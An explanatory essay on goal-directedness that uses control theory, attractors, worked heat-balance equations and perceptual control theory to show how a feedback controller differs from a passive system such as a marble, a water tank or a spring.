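# Feedback control and attractors: how to tell whether a system or one of its parts is directed at a goal

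## Controllers, attractors and the problem of goals

A system is goal-directed when its behaviour aims at some outcome, as a cat's does when it chases a mouse. We easily describe people and animals this way, but simpler systems are harder to classify. If you push a marble up the side of a bowl, it rolls back to the bottom. If you open a window on a cold day in a room with a thermostat, the room cools, the furnace comes on, and the temperature climbs back to the setting. Both systems return to their earlier state after a disturbance, yet people commonly say that the thermostat aims at a temperature, and hardly anyone says that the marble aims at the bottom of the bowl.

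The philosopher Ernest Nagel built this difference into his theory. According to Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, Nagel named two marks of a goal-directed system. It can reach the same end from several starting points and by several routes, and it adjusts itself to keep to that end when disturbed. Nagel then added a condition, which Okasha finds somewhat obscure, to exclude processes that follow from simple physical law, such as a marble coming to rest in a bowl. The extra condition is understandable, since a marble also reaches the bottom from anywhere on the side and returns there after a push. Anyone who says that a thermostat has a goal and a marble doesn't must therefore point to some difference other than the return to an end state.

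### The marble

The *state* of a system is everything about it at one moment that is needed to work out what it will do next, which for the marble is its position and velocity. An *equilibrium* is a state in which the system stays if nothing disturbs it. A marble at rest at the bottom of the bowl is in equilibrium, and so is one balanced on top of an upturned bowl, although the slightest touch makes it roll off. An *attractor* is a state, or set of states, that a system moves towards from many starting points and returns to after small pushes. The bottom of the bowl is an attractor, but the top of the upturned bowl is not, because a marble pushed off it does not return.

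The *basin of attraction* is the set of starting states from which the system ends up at a given attractor. A marble released from rest anywhere inside the rim of a bowl is in the basin. A marble at the very bottom is outside it if it is moving fast enough to fly out of the bowl, because the marble's state includes its velocity as well as its position. Mathematicians differ over the exact definitions. Milnor makes "many starting points" precise by requiring that a randomly chosen start have a positive chance of leading to the attractor.

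The marble settles at the bottom of the bowl because friction takes away its energy. MathWorld's *Attractor* points out that systems that conserve their energy have no attractors. In a frictionless bowl, the marble would roll back and forth forever, passing through the bottom each time. The only energy the real marble can lose is what the hand put in by pushing it up the side. A *passive system*, such as the marble or a spring, can give back only the energy that something else has put into it.

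### Once round the thermostat's loop

Describing the thermostat takes more terms because it has more parts. Pearson's *An Overview and Brief History of Feedback Control*, a textbook chapter for engineers, describes a house on a morning when the outside air stays at 50°F. The thermostat is set to 55°F until six o'clock, when the setting rises to 65°F. The room temperature is the *controlled variable*, the quantity that the device keeps near a *reference value*, or set point, which is now 65°F. A *sensor* in the thermostat measures the room temperature. The *controller* subtracts this measurement from the reference value to get the *error*, which is about ten degrees at six o'clock, so it opens the gas valve of the furnace. The furnace is the *actuator*, the part that can change the controlled variable. It warms the room, which closes the feedback loop by raising the sensor's reading and shrinking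 the error.

Heat meanwhile leaks out through the walls and roof, faster when the wind blows or someone leaves a door open. This leak is the *disturbance*, an outside influence that would move the controlled variable if nothing opposed it. The loop opposes it because a fall in temperature leads to more heating and a rise leads to less. In *negative feedback* like this, a change in a variable causes effects that oppose the change. In positive feedback, the effects add to the change, as when a microphone picks up its own loudspeaker and the sound system howls.

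A household thermostat of this kind only switches the furnace on and off. The room warms to slightly above the setting, the furnace stops, the room cools to slightly below the setting, and the furnace starts again. The thermostat does nothing to cool the room. When the room is too warm, the furnace stays off and heat leaks to the colder air outside. The room is then settling passively, like a marble rolling downhill, even though this half of the cycle looks like correction.

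The loop also holds steady whatever the sensor measures, which may not be what the owner cares about. If the thermostat hangs near a fire, the rest of the study stays cold. Pearson's chapter repeats a story about a new worker in a nitroglycerin factory who was told to keep a temperature reading below 300 degrees. A supervisor found the batch dangerously hot and the worker holding the thermometer under the cold tap.

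*Gain* is how much corrective output a controller produces per unit of error. A thermostat is either on or off, so it illustrates gain poorly, and the textbook uses a car's cruise control instead. In this simplified car, each degree of throttle adds 10 mph, and a hill with a 1% slope slows the car by 5 mph. If the device fixes the throttle at the position that gives 65 mph on the flat, without using the speedometer, the car drops to 60 on the hill. If the device instead uses the speedometer reading and opens the throttle ten degrees for every mile per hour of error, the same hill slows the car by only about a twentieth of a mile per hour.

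The drawback is a small standing error. The car now does about 64.4 mph on level ground, because with no error the controller would close the throttle. This is *proportional control*, in which the output depends on the present error, so a lasting disturbance always leaves some error behind. *Integral control* depends on the error summed over time. Even a tiny error keeps adding to the correction until the error is gone, so a constant disturbance is eventually cancelled completely. Raising the gain also shrinks the standing error, but too high a gain can make a loop unstable.

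### How a future state could explain a present event

Engineers had built feedback loops for some two thousand years before anyone offered them as a model of purpose. Cziko's *The Engineering of Purpose* begins the history with Ktesibios, a mechanic in Alexandria in the third century BC. His water clock needed a steady flow, so the water in one of its vessels had to stay at a constant level. James Watt's governor for steam engines came in 1788. Meanwhile, the idea of purpose had fallen into disrepute in science.

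Teleology, the explanation of things by their ends, seemed to need causes that come after their effects. Suppose we say that a gas valve opened so that the room would reach 65°F. The room is not yet at 65°F when the valve opens, and if the gas runs out, it never will be. It is hard to see how a state that does not exist yet, and perhaps never will, could explain the valve opening now. *Perceptual Control Theory at 40* (Powers, 1994) describes how most behavioural scientists refused for this reason to say that organisms produce outcomes on purpose. They held that an outcome is the effect of converging causes and cannot also be what makes them converge.

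The physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow offered a way round the difficulty in an essay during the Second World War. Wiener and Bigelow had been trying to build a device for anti-aircraft guns that would predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, traces the essay to that work and counts it as central to the founding of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and animals.

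*Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) classifies behaviour by what an observer can see from outside. It first separates active behaviour, in which the object supplies the energy of its output, from passive behaviour, in which it does not. A thrown stone is passive by this rule, and so is the marble, which is therefore excluded before the paper considers purpose. But the rule is crude. The paper also classes a bird's soaring flight as passive, because the energy the bird controls stays outside it.

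Active behaviour then counts as purposeful if it may be interpreted as directed to a goal, meaning a final condition in which the object stands in a definite relation to some other object or event. A target-seeking torpedo meets this definition. A clock does not, because its movement has no final condition to reach, even though someone designed it for a purpose. The paper admits that "may be interpreted" is vague, and it adds precision by distinguishing purposeful behaviour that is steered by the error, the difference between the object's state at any moment and the final state. It calls this kind teleological and equates it with behaviour under negative feedback. A snake's strike at a frog is not teleological in this sense. The snake needs a signal from the frog to aim, but the strike is too fast for further signals to alter it on the way.

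On this account, purpose no longer needs a future cause. The valve opens because the reading is ten degrees below the setting, and both exist now. In the next chapter of the same book, *A Psychological Perspective on Purpose*, Cziko explains that the system has a goal state, compares it with current conditions and acts on the difference until little or none remains. Rosenblueth and colleagues were more guarded. They wrote that purposefulness in their sense is independent of causality, and they declined to discuss final causes. Later writers reasonably concluded from their essay that the present error is the cause.

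Okasha describes two ways besides feedback to explain goal-directedness without having a future state cause a present one. On one view, the agent's prior intention causes the goal-directed action. The biologist Ernst Mayr instead appealed to a program, chiefly a genetic one, that exists before the process begins. In each case something already present stands in for the future state, as the reference value does in feedback.

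But nothing in the future moves the marble either. It moves according to the slope under it at that moment, and near the bottom of a round bowl the push back towards the middle grows with the marble's distance from it, much as a controller's output grows with the error. Removing backward causation therefore makes it legitimate to talk about goals, but doesn't show which systems we should describe as having them.

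### Romeo and the iron filings

An older test for whether something is directed at a goal is to see what it does when its route is blocked. In *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), James compares iron filings drawn to a magnet with Romeo drawn to Juliet. Both move in a straight line if nothing is in the way. If a card covers the magnet's poles, the filings press against it indefinitely and never go round the edge, but Romeo soon climbs a wall that separates him from Juliet or finds another way past it. For the lover, James writes, "it is the end which is fixed, the path may be modified indefinitely."

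James draws the same contrast between air bubbles and a frog. Bubbles rising through water stay trapped under an upturned jar, while a frog in the same position explores until it gets out by going down under the rim. James also reports physiologists' finding that a headless frog with acid on its right knee wipes it off with its right foot and, if it loses that foot, often uses the left.

James was looking for a mark of mind and had no theory of feedback. Cziko later read the frog and Romeo as control systems, which vary what they do to bring a perceived state to its reference value. This reading fits well but not completely. A thermostat can only vary how long the furnace burns. If the gas valve jams, the thermostat keeps calling for heat, much as the filings stay pressed against the card. Going round the wall takes a second means and some way of switching to it, and a single loop has neither.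 James's criterion is therefore stricter than the one that separates a thermostat from a marble, and a system can be a good controller without meeting it.

### Where the two classes overlap

Controllers and systems with attractors overlap, so a case can be both. Any controller that succeeds in holding a variable at a fixed reference value gives the whole loop an attractor at that value. For example, the room, thermostat and furnace together form one system, whose state includes the temperature and whether the furnace is burning. From a wide range of starting temperatures, this system ends up in the same narrow cycle around 65°F, and it returns to that cycle after someone opens a door. The cycle is therefore an attractor by the definition given for the marble.

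Powers shows the same thing with a seesaw. A heavy child sits on the ground at one end and a light child hangs in the air at the other, and the forces balance. A bystander then presses down on the light child's end until the board is level. The children and the board on their own are now far from equilibrium, but the forces balance when the bystander is included. The board now balances at a different angle, and something inside the bystander determines that angle. If the bystander decides to hold the board at a slant, it will stay there.

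From this example one can read off what Powers thinks a controller adds:

- Sensing runs one way. Looking at the board puts no measurable force on it.
- The bystander amplifies a faint signal into a large push.
- The energy for the push comes from the bystander's own store, in this case past meals.
- The bystander can change the reference value, and the board then follows.

The marble has none of these. The bowl's slope acts on the marble without measuring anything, and moving the resting place requires tilting or reshaping the bowl.

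The overlap is only partial, because a controller can also fail. Rosenblueth and colleagues imagine a machine that steers by the light of a moving target and overshoots. The error now has the opposite sign and is larger, so the machine swings back harder, and the swings grow until it misses the target. They saw the same pattern in patients with damage to the cerebellum, whose hand shakes more and more widely as it brings a glass of water to the mouth. Both cases have a goal and an error signal but no attractor at the goal. A furnace too small for the coldest night fails without oscillating. It runs continuously, and the room settles below the setting, at the temperature where the heat coming in equals the heat going out.

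Such a balance between opposing flows or forces, with no reference value, is a *settling point*. *Homeostasis and Causal Control* (Weinberger 2025) gives the example of a bathtub with the tap running and the drain open. Deeper water drains faster, so the depth settles where outflow matches inflow and resists change. This is also negative feedback in the broad sense, which is why Weinberger denies that negative feedback distinguishes even Watt's governor from simpler stabilising processes. The cold room with the overworked furnace behaves like the tub for the moment, even though it has a thermostat.

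Specialists have missed the distinction too. Cziko repeats Powers's story about a future president of the American Society for Cybernetics who said that one could explain purposeful behaviour the way Newton's gravity explains a drop of water sliding down a slope. Others argue against drawing the distinction sharply. Heylighen (2022), in *The Meaning and Origin of Goal-Directedness*, takes a goal to be an attractor, provided that it lies far from equilibrium. Still others have objected that feedback itself is not enough for a goal.

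We start with the observation that a system returns after a push, and we still have to find what a controller has that an attractor lacks. Writing both systems as equations shows where they differ on paper. We can then disturb the real system, observe its response, and look inside it for a reference value. Only then does it make sense to ask whether an attractor or a feedback loop is enough for a system to have a goal, and what role a given part plays in reaching it.

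## Writing both systems as equations

An equation of motion gives the rate at which a system's state changes, for each state it can be in. If a controller moved its controlled variable differently from a passive system, their equations of motion would have to differ. A heated room is a convenient case because one can replace the heater with something that plainly isn't a controller and compare the two. The following comparisons, of a heater with a tank of water and of a controller with a spring, were derived for this report rather than taken from a published source, and a reader can check them with pencil and paper.

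### A heater and a tank of water

A room loses heat through its walls at a rate of k(T − Tout) watts, where T is the room temperature and Tout is the outside temperature, both in Celsius, and k is the number of watts lost per degree of difference. Let k be 100. Without heating, the room ends up at the outside temperature. If the outside temperature drops from 0 to −10 degrees, the room cools by the full 10 degrees.

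Now install an electric heater under proportional control. A thermometer measures T, a controller subtracts the reading from the reference value r, and the heater supplies G(r − T) watts. The gain G is 900 watts per degree of error, and r is 20 degrees. The temperature then changes according to heat in minus heat out:

C dT/dt = G(r − T) − k(T − Tout)

Here C is the room's heat capacity, the energy that warms it by one degree. At equilibrium the temperature no longer changes, so G(r − T) equals k(T − Tout). Collecting the terms in T gives the equilibrium temperature:

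T* = (k Tout + G r)/(k + G)

When it is 0 degrees outside, this comes to 18,000 divided by 1,000, or 18 degrees. The heater gives out 1,800 watts, exactly what the walls lose at that temperature. When it is −10 outside, the room settles at 17 degrees and the heater gives out 2,700 watts. The heater's extra output limits the room's fall to one degree when the outside temperature falls by ten.

Like the cruise control, the room has a lasting error, which is always a tenth of the gap between 20 and the outside temperature because k/(k + G) is a tenth. Staddon, in *Direct Orientation and Feedback*, shows that the size of such an error depends on the loop gain, the product of the gains around the loop, which for this room is 900/100, or 9. Åström and Murray (2020), in *Feedback Systems*, give an example of a process that responds more slowly, where gains of 1, 2 and 5 leave errors of 50%, 33%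 and 17%, and a gain of 8 makes the loop unstable. The room's equation has no such limit only because the heater in it responds instantly, whereas a real radiator takes minutes to warm up.

The heater also speeds up the room's recovery. Suppose C is one kilowatt-hour per degree and someone chills the room by airing it. An unheated room takes about ten hours to reverse 63% of the temperature drop, and the heated room takes one.

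The second system is the same room without the heater, thermometer and controller. Part of one wall is now a sheet of metal, with a large tank of water at 20 degrees on the other side. The metal conducts 900 watts for every degree by which the water is warmer than the room, so it supplies 900(20 − T) watts. This is G(r − T) with the same values of G and r as before, so the equation for T is also the same. The room again settles at 18 degrees when it is 0 outside and at 17 when it is −10, and it recovers from a chill just as quickly. But heat is only flowing from warm water to cooler air, and nothing measures the room's temperature or compares it with anything.

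As long as the heater stays within its working range, no one could tell from a record of temperatures which of the two was behind the wall. The equation also doesn't determine which of its terms is the controller. If we write the heat loss as a heat gain of k(Tout − T) watts, it has the same form as the heater's term. The outdoors is then a controller with a reference value of Tout and a gain of 100, and the tank is a disturbance. The room ends up near 20 only because the gain of 900 is larger than the gain of 100.

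Control engineers normally start from two equations. *Control Principles of Complex Networks* (Liu and Barabási, 2016) gives the standard form of the first, in which the rate of change depends on the state and on a separate input, u. The second equation, the control law, gives u, and substituting it into the first eliminates u. One of the paper's examples is a stick balanced on a palm, where u is the position of the hand. For small tilts, the top of the stick accelerates away from the point above the hand, and the acceleration increases with its distance from that point. Suppose the person always moves the hand somewhat further than the top has moved, and further still if the top is moving outwards fast. Substituting this rule turns the stick's equation into that of a damped spring, or of a marble rocking to rest at the bottom of a bowl.

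Keeping u as a separate term in the equations would preserve the difference between the stick and the marble, but it doesn't help with the tank, because one can also write u = G(r − T) for the metal wall and call it a control law.

### Adding integral control

The tank can stand in for proportional control because both leave an error. Integral control looks harder to imitate. Give the heater's output an extra part, q, which rises by H watts per hour for every degree of error:

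dq/dt = H(r − T)

The room can settle only if q stops changing, which happens only when T equals r. So when it is 0 degrees outside, the room settles at exactly 20 degrees. At that point q has risen to 2,000 watts, which equals the whole heat loss, and the proportional part has fallen to zero. When it is −10 degrees outside, q rises to 3,000 watts and the room again settles at 20 degrees.

It takes time for q to climb. Suppose H is 250 and the outside temperature drops suddenly from 0 to −10. The room starts to cool at one degree an hour. After two hours it reaches its lowest point, about 0.7 degrees below the setting, and after twelve it is within 0.05 degrees of 20. With a larger H it would overshoot. Without the proportional part it would swing above and below 20 for a couple of days. The course notes *PI control* mention this drawback of integral control alone, which removes the lasting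 error but makes the response slow and oscillating.

Åström and Murray give a proof that applies to many systems besides rooms. Suppose the controller's output and the error both settle to constant values. If the constant error were not zero, its running sum would grow without limit, and so would the output, so the output would not have settled. The error must therefore be zero. The proof assumes that the process has a steady state, but not that it is linear. Åström and Murray report that engineers sometimes call this result the magic of integral action. Boyd's *Integral action* shows it for a heated metal plate, whose temperature error goes to zero under a constant disturbance.

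A metal wall can't do this, because the temperature of a room between a tank and the outdoors is a weighted average of their temperatures, so colder weather always lowers it a little. But the absence of a lasting error doesn't show that a system contains a real controller, since a passive spring can also have no lasting error.

### A spring that controls its speed

Attach a mass m to a spring and push it with a constant force F. Its velocity v changes according to

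m dv/dt = F − d v − f

where d is the friction per unit of speed and f is the pull of the spring. The pull is the spring's stiffness s times its stretch. Stretch is accumulated velocity, so df/dt = s v.

To compare this with the room, write the room's equations in terms of the error e, which is r − T:

C de/dt = k(r − Tout) − (k + G)e − q, with dq/dt = H e

These are the spring's equations in other letters.

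| Room under integral control | Mass on a spring |
|---|---|
| error, e | velocity, v |
| heat capacity, C | mass, m |
| heat loss at the set temperature, k(r − Tout) | constant force, F |
| heat loss and proportional gain together, k + G | friction, d |
| accumulated heater output, q | pull of the spring, f |
| integral gain, H | stiffness, s |

The mass on the spring therefore behaves as if something controlled its velocity, with a reference value of zero, against any constant force. If the spring has a stiffness of 100 newtons per metre, adding a weight of 5 newtons makes the mass bob for a while and come to rest 5 centimetres lower. Adding 10 newtons instead makes it come to rest 10 centimetres lower. The velocity returns to exactly zero in both cases, as the room's error did.

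If we instead take the position of the mass as the controlled variable, the same spring counts as a proportional controller with a lasting error of 5 or 10 centimetres. Whether the control is integral or proportional depends on which variable the observer picks.

The spring accumulates only distance. Boyd similarly notes that an engineered loop has integral action if there is an integrator anywhere in it, whether in the controller or in the thing it controls. A mass pushed by a force has integration "built in", because its position is the sum of its past motion. An accumulating term is therefore weak evidence that some component stores an error. Whether integral control requires a reference value inside the system is a separate question.

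### What the equation leaves out

The term G(r − T) gives the heating power in watts, whatever the source. The tank supplies heat that was already stored in its water. Fifty cubic metres of water, about the volume of a small swimming pool, releases about 58 kilowatt-hours when it cools by one degree. At 1,800 watts the tank would cool by about three-quarters of a degree a day, and the room would cool with it. The electric heater can keep supplying heat for as long as it has electricity.

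The tank and its wall form a passive system, as the marble and the spring do. Over any period, such a system gives out no more energy than it held at the start plus whatever went in. Whether a system counts as passive depends on where one draws the boundary, since a heater boxed up with a charged battery can also give out only what the charger put in. It is more useful to ask whether the part that responds to the error also supplies the power for the correction. A thermometer and a controller use a tiny current to regulate 1,800 watts from elsewhere, whereas the temperature difference itself drives heat across the metal wall.

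The equation also omits the direction of influence. The water cools as it warms the room, and this is hard to notice only because the tank is large. If a bonfire heated the room to 30 degrees, the water would start to warm up, but the thermostat's dial would still point to 20. Ashby (1956), in *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, describes how to check such influences one at a time, by holding everything else fixed, changing one part, and seeing whether another part then behaves differently.

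Ashby defined feedback as existing whenever two parts each affect the other. Practical engineers objected that an ordinary pendulum would then have feedback between its position and its momentum, which they found somewhat mystical. Ashby thought the exact definition hardly mattered, because the idea of feedback is of little use in richly connected systems. The definition matters more when deciding whether something has a goal, since under the broad one the marble has feedback too. Engineers do apply the idea that widely. *Interconnection Schemes in Modeling and Control* describes negative feedback as the most common structure for connecting systems, especially passive ones. So a feedback diagram of two connected things is not evidence that either senses the other.

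Willems (1997), in *On Interconnections, Control, and Feedback*, suggests a sharper test for one-way influence. In a simple electrical circuit, imposing a voltage produces a current, and imposing that current produces the same voltage. But imposing a voltage on an amplifier's output does not produce the matching voltage at its input. The metal wall is like the simple circuit, because if an outside device forces 1,800 watts through it, a difference of two degrees appears between its faces. The controller is like the amplifier. If someone bypasses it and runs the heater at 1,800 watts on a workbench outdoors, the thermometer in the room doesn't move to 18 degrees.

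But Willems raises this contrast to argue that control doesn't require one-way influence. His example is an automatic door closer, which is a spring with a damper. Its designer picks the spring and the damping so that the door shuts quickly without banging and isn't too hard to open. On the textbook scheme, the closer would be a controller that measures the door's angle and puts out a force. It would also have to respond to the door's acceleration, which engineers avoid because it magnifies measurement noise, yet a real door closer has no noise problem. The force could equally be treated as the input and the angle as the output. Physically, the door and the closer play symmetric roles, and Willems adds that many temperature and pressure controllers are also examples of this. *Solutions Exercises Set 5* (2002), from a graduate course on mathematical models, goes further and calls causality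 a red herring in physical systems, on the grounds that their variables occur together. That seems right for the wall and the spring, but it is too strong for the amplifier.

Willems still calls the closer a controller. He thinks that telling a controller from the thing it controls requires knowing how the whole came to exist as a purposeful system. By that standard, the metal wall is also a controller if somebody installed it to keep the room warm. This usage is reasonable for an engineer, but it can't help us find out whether an unfamiliar system has a purpose, because we would need to know the answer before applying the word. In the narrower sense, a controller has to sense the variable, and neither the wall nor the door closer does.

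The linear equation also leaves out the limits of real devices. Suppose the heater can give out at most 3,000 watts, which it reaches when the temperature outside is about −13 degrees. Below that point, the room cools by a full degree for every degree the temperature outside drops. At −20, the formula gives a room temperature of 16 degrees. The tank would keep the room that warm, but the heater can keep it only 30 degrees warmer than the air outside, so the room settles at 10 degrees. Åström and Murray describe this as a broken loop, because the heater's output no longer depends on the measurement. The two arrangements also differ when it is above 20 degrees outside and the formula gives negative heating. The wall then carries heat back into the tank, but the heater can only stay off.

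When an actuator reaches its limit, the output that an integral controller commands can differ from the output that the actuator delivers. Åström and Murray simulate a car whose cruise control meets a hill so steep that the throttle opens fully. The engine then pulls only slightly harder than gravity, so the car regains speed slowly while the error keeps accumulating. The car is back at its set speed twenty seconds after reaching the hill, but the controller still commands more throttle than is available, so the car goes too fast and needs another fifteen seconds to settle. A spring has no commanded pull separate from its actual pull. It does stop compressing when its coils touch, though, so a limit alone is poor evidence of control.

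The last omission is whether the sensing and the acting are distinct. In *The Origins of Feedback Control*, Mayr (1970) discusses a windmill that raises this problem. Edmund Lee's mill, patented in 1745, had sails that could pivot and a counterweight that held them pitched forward. When the wind grew too strong for the counterweight, the sails tilted the other way and the mill slowed down. Mayr argues that this was not feedback control, because nothing sensed the mill's speed. He relies on a definition that American electrical engineers adopted in 1951, which requires a system to compare variables and use the difference for control. A mill that Thomas Mead patented in 1787 qualifies, because a whirling pendulum measured the mill's speed and adjusted the area of the sails. Lee's sails, like the metal wall, give roughly the right result without a measurement.

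But the sensor and the actuator needn't be separate objects. In the water clock of Ktesibios, a single float rises with the water and throttles the inflow, and Mayr counts it as the earliest known device for feedback control. You can still separate the two jobs by lifting the float with a finger, which stops the inflow even though the vessel is no fuller than before.

### Warming the thermometer by hand

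The same interference works on the heated room. It is 0 degrees outside, the room is at 18 degrees, and the heater is giving out 1,800 watts. Someone warms the thermometer with a hand until it reads one degree too high. The controller now subtracts 19 from 20, and the heater drops to 900 watts, although the room is no warmer. If the hand keeps the reading one degree too high, the room cools until it settles at 17.1 degrees.

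We can now see what was wrong with the equation. It used the letter T for two different quantities, the temperature of the room and the reading on the thermometer. With R for the reading, it becomes

C dT/dt = G(r − R) − k(T − Tout)

In normal use R and T are equal, so the two versions behave the same way. The hand makes R differ from T. The wall's equation has no R, because the temperature of the room itself drives the heat through the metal.

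A sceptic could try warming the metal instead. This slightly reduces the flow of heat out of the tank, but the few watts from the hand go into the room or the water, and the room would end up warmer by less than a hundredth of a degree. The same few watts applied to the thermometer cut the heating by 900 watts and make the room colder. The two effects have opposite signs and very different sizes, so they would be hard to confuse.

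A better controller passes more of the thermometer's error on to the room. Under integral control the heater brings the reading to exactly 20, so a thermometer that reads one degree too high leaves the room at exactly 19. The worker who cooled a thermometer under the tap while his nitroglycerin overheated produced an error of the opposite sign, since his thermometer read too low.

Biologists have played the trick on animals. Some maggots crawl away from light by swinging their heads from side to side and comparing the brightness. Staddon describes experimenters who switched an overhead lamp on whenever a maggot turned one way and off when it turned the other. The maggot crawled in the direction that turned the lamp off, and experimenters could even lead it into brighter light this way. Other animals turn until there is no difference in light between their two eyes. If an experimenter covers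 one eye and lights the scene evenly, the difference never disappears, so the animal walks in circles.

The test reveals a sensor but not the loop's reference value. In Staddon's model of steering, the animal turns at a rate proportional to the difference in light reaching its two eyes, so it ends up facing the light. When Staddon adds a constant to the turning rate, the model animal settles at a fixed angle to the light, much as an ant does when it uses the sun to find its way home. An injured leg that always pulled an animal to one side could add the same constant. The angle would be the reference value for the ant but a lasting error for the injured animal.

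A system can also have a sensor without having a closed loop. Suppose a heater is controlled by an outdoor thermometer and supplies 100 watts for every degree by which the outside air is below 20. When it is 0 degrees outside, the heater supplies 2,000 watts and keeps the room at exactly 20. If someone warms the thermometer by hand, the heater's output falls, so it passes the test of fooling the sensor. But if someone opens a window, so that the room loses 150 watts per degree instead of 100, the room cools to about 13 degrees and the heater's output stays the same. The proportional controller would have held the room at about 17. After fooling a sensor, one should therefore also check that the actuator's work changes what the sensor measures.

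All this requires finding the sensor. In a room, it is the thermometer on the wall, but in an animal or an economy, people may not know where the sensor is or which variable it measures. They then have to start by disturbing a variable they suspect is controlled and recording what opposes the disturbance, including any statistical traces the opposition leaves.

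## Disturbing the system and reading the response

The usual procedure for this comes from perceptual control theory, an account of behaviour that William Powers began developing from control engineering in the 1950s. The theory holds that organisms act to keep what they perceive close to their own reference values. *The Dispute Over Control Theory* (Powers, 1993) describes this as control of input rather than output, and one of its examples is a camera with automatic exposure. An observer can easily see the iris open and close as the light changes, but the camera moves the iris to keep the amount of light that reaches the film constant.

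Psychologists have often treated a change in an animal's surroundings as a stimulus and what the animal does next as a response. Powers treats the same change as a disturbance to a controlled quantity. If a cloud covers the sun, a camera's automatic iris opens because less light reaches the photocell. It would also open if someone held a dark filter in front of the camera, although the camera can't identify clouds or filters. An observer who records only stimuli and responses may never notice the controlled quantity that links them.

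### The test for the controlled variable

Powers's procedure for finding that quantity is called the test for the controlled variable. It goes like this:

1. Guess a variable that the system might be controlling.
2. Choose a disturbance that ought to change the variable, and work out how large the change would be if nothing opposed it.
3. Apply the disturbance and compare the actual change with the predicted one. If they match, drop the guess and try another variable.
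4. If the actual change is much smaller, find what is opposing the disturbance, and check that it is large enough to account for the difference.
5. Find how the system could be sensing the variable, block that, and apply the disturbance again. If the opposition stops, the system was controlling the variable, or something closely tied to it.

In the heated room example, suppose an investigator can't see whether a heater or a tank of warm water is behind the wall. The outside temperature drops from 0 to −10 degrees. With a constant heat supply, the room would also cool by ten degrees, from 18 to 8, but it cools by only one. The investigator finds that the heat supply has risen from 1,800 to 2,700 watts, just enough to make up the other nine degrees.

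The heater and the tank give the same result until the investigator tries to block the sensing. Suppose the wall hides a heater, and the investigator seals its thermometer in a box that stays at 18 degrees. The heater now gives out 1,800 watts whatever the weather, so the same drop in the outside temperature cools the room to 8 degrees. If the wall hides a tank, there is no thermometer to seal. The investigator can stop the tank from opposing the drop only by insulating the metal, which also stops the heat, so the room ends up at −10 degrees. Unlike the heater, the tank can't keep heating the room without responding to it, because the flow of heat through the metal is both its output and its response.

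Comparing actual and predicted changes can rule out a passive system earlier, but only if the investigator knows enough mechanics. Kennaway (2015), in *When causation does not imply correlation*, points out that a nail may hold an object in place very well against the forces on it, yet nobody calls a nail a control system. The psychologist Richard Marken, a leading defender of Powers's theory, similarly claimed in the comments under Andrew Wilson's *A Quick Review and Analysis of Perceptual Control Theory* (2016) that a mass on a spring controls nothing, because a push is "fully effective" and the mass returns only when the push ends.

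This is right if the prediction already includes the spring. A weight of 5 newtons should lower the mass on the earlier spring by 5 centimetres, and it does. An investigator who didn't know about the spring would expect the mass to keep falling and would mistake the shortfall for opposition. The same mistake is easy to make with a living limb. Wilson replied to Marken that a limb can act partly as a damped spring, so the nervous system doesn't have to control it at every point of a movement. Some of an arm's resistance to a push may therefore be passive.

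In *The Study of Living Control Systems*, Marken also finds the idea behind the test in James's comparison of Romeo with iron filings, where only Romeo gets round the obstacle. Marken therefore thinks Rosenblueth and colleagues were wrong to treat heading for a goal as enough to make behaviour purposeful.

### Measuring how strongly a system resists

Kennaway measures a controller's performance with a disturbance rejection ratio. This is the standard deviation of the disturbance (how widely it varies) divided by the standard deviation of the error. Both have to be in the same units, so the disturbance here means the change it would cause if nothing opposed it. A ratio of 1 means the system does nothing to reduce the disturbance's effect, while a ratio of 20 means the error varies only a twentieth as much as the disturbance.

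In the heated room, a ten-degree change outside becomes a one-degree change inside, so the ratio is 10. The room with the tank also has a ratio of 10, and a nail would have a far higher one. The ratio therefore measures the strength of the resistance but doesn't identify its source.

A real controller can also score badly if the investigator chooses the wrong disturbance. Kennaway notes that the controller must be able to handle the disturbance's size and speed. If the disturbance changes much faster than the controller can respond, it reverses before the controller's output has moved much, and the variable follows the disturbance. If it is too large, it drives the controller to its limit, as very cold weather does to the heater. This makes controlled variables awkward for ordinary experiments, in which the experimenter fixes one variable and watches the others. An experimenter who tries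 to fix a controlled variable will either overpower the controller, and so study it in an abnormal state, or fail and only add another disturbance.

A changing reference value can mislead too. In one of Kennaway's simulations, the reference value varied as widely as the disturbance and independently of it. The controlled variable followed the reference value with a correlation of 0.998. An observer who assumed a fixed reference value would have seen the variable vary about as widely as the disturbance and concluded that nothing controlled it. Living things often change what they are aiming at, so a failed test is weaker evidence against control than a passed test is for it.

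### The knot and the dot

In a tracking task, a person has to keep one thing lined up with another. Powers devised a simple demonstration of this with rubber bands, and Willett, Marken and colleagues (2017) filmed a version of it for *Control blindness*. Two people stood at a whiteboard, each with a pen through one loop of a rubber band knotted in the middle. The demonstrator moved his pen freely. The volunteer had been told to keep the knot over a dot on the board, but the people who later watched the video didn't hear that instruction.

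If the two halves of the band are equally stretchy, the knot stays halfway between the pens. When the demonstrator moves his pen 10 centimetres and the volunteer does nothing, the knot should move 5 centimetres. The band halves the effect of the movement without any control. To bring the knot back, the volunteer has to move his own pen 10 centimetres the opposite way, so he draws a mirror image of whatever the demonstrator draws.

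Willett and colleagues measured the pens and the knot frame by frame, and built a computer model with separate controllers for the knot's horizontal and vertical positions. The model received the demonstrator's pen movements as a disturbance to the knot and produced pen movements in response. After they adjusted its gains, response speeds and reference values to fit the video, the model's movements correlated with the volunteer's at 0.98 and differed from them by about 3% of the volunteer's range of movement.

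The model fit best when its reference values put the knot slightly away from the dot. With reference values exactly at the dot, the typical deviation was more than twice as large. Willett and colleagues attribute this to the volunteer's angle of view, from which the knot seemed to cover the dot when it was slightly to one side. He was keeping the knot in place as he saw it. An investigator who measured only the true distance would have missed the controlled variable and found only one closely tied to it.

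A rule that simply mirrored the demonstrator's pen would have produced similar movements, so the high correlation is weaker evidence than it looks. Willett and colleagues argue that the mirroring was a side effect, since their model mirrored the demonstrator even though it had no input for the position of his pen. This shows that the volunteer didn't need to aim at mirroring, but he could still have been doing so. An observer who hadn't heard the instructions could tell which he was doing by making his half of the band twice as stiff as the other. To hold the knot still, he would then have to move only half as far as the demonstrator, whereas a person aiming to mirror would still move the full distance.

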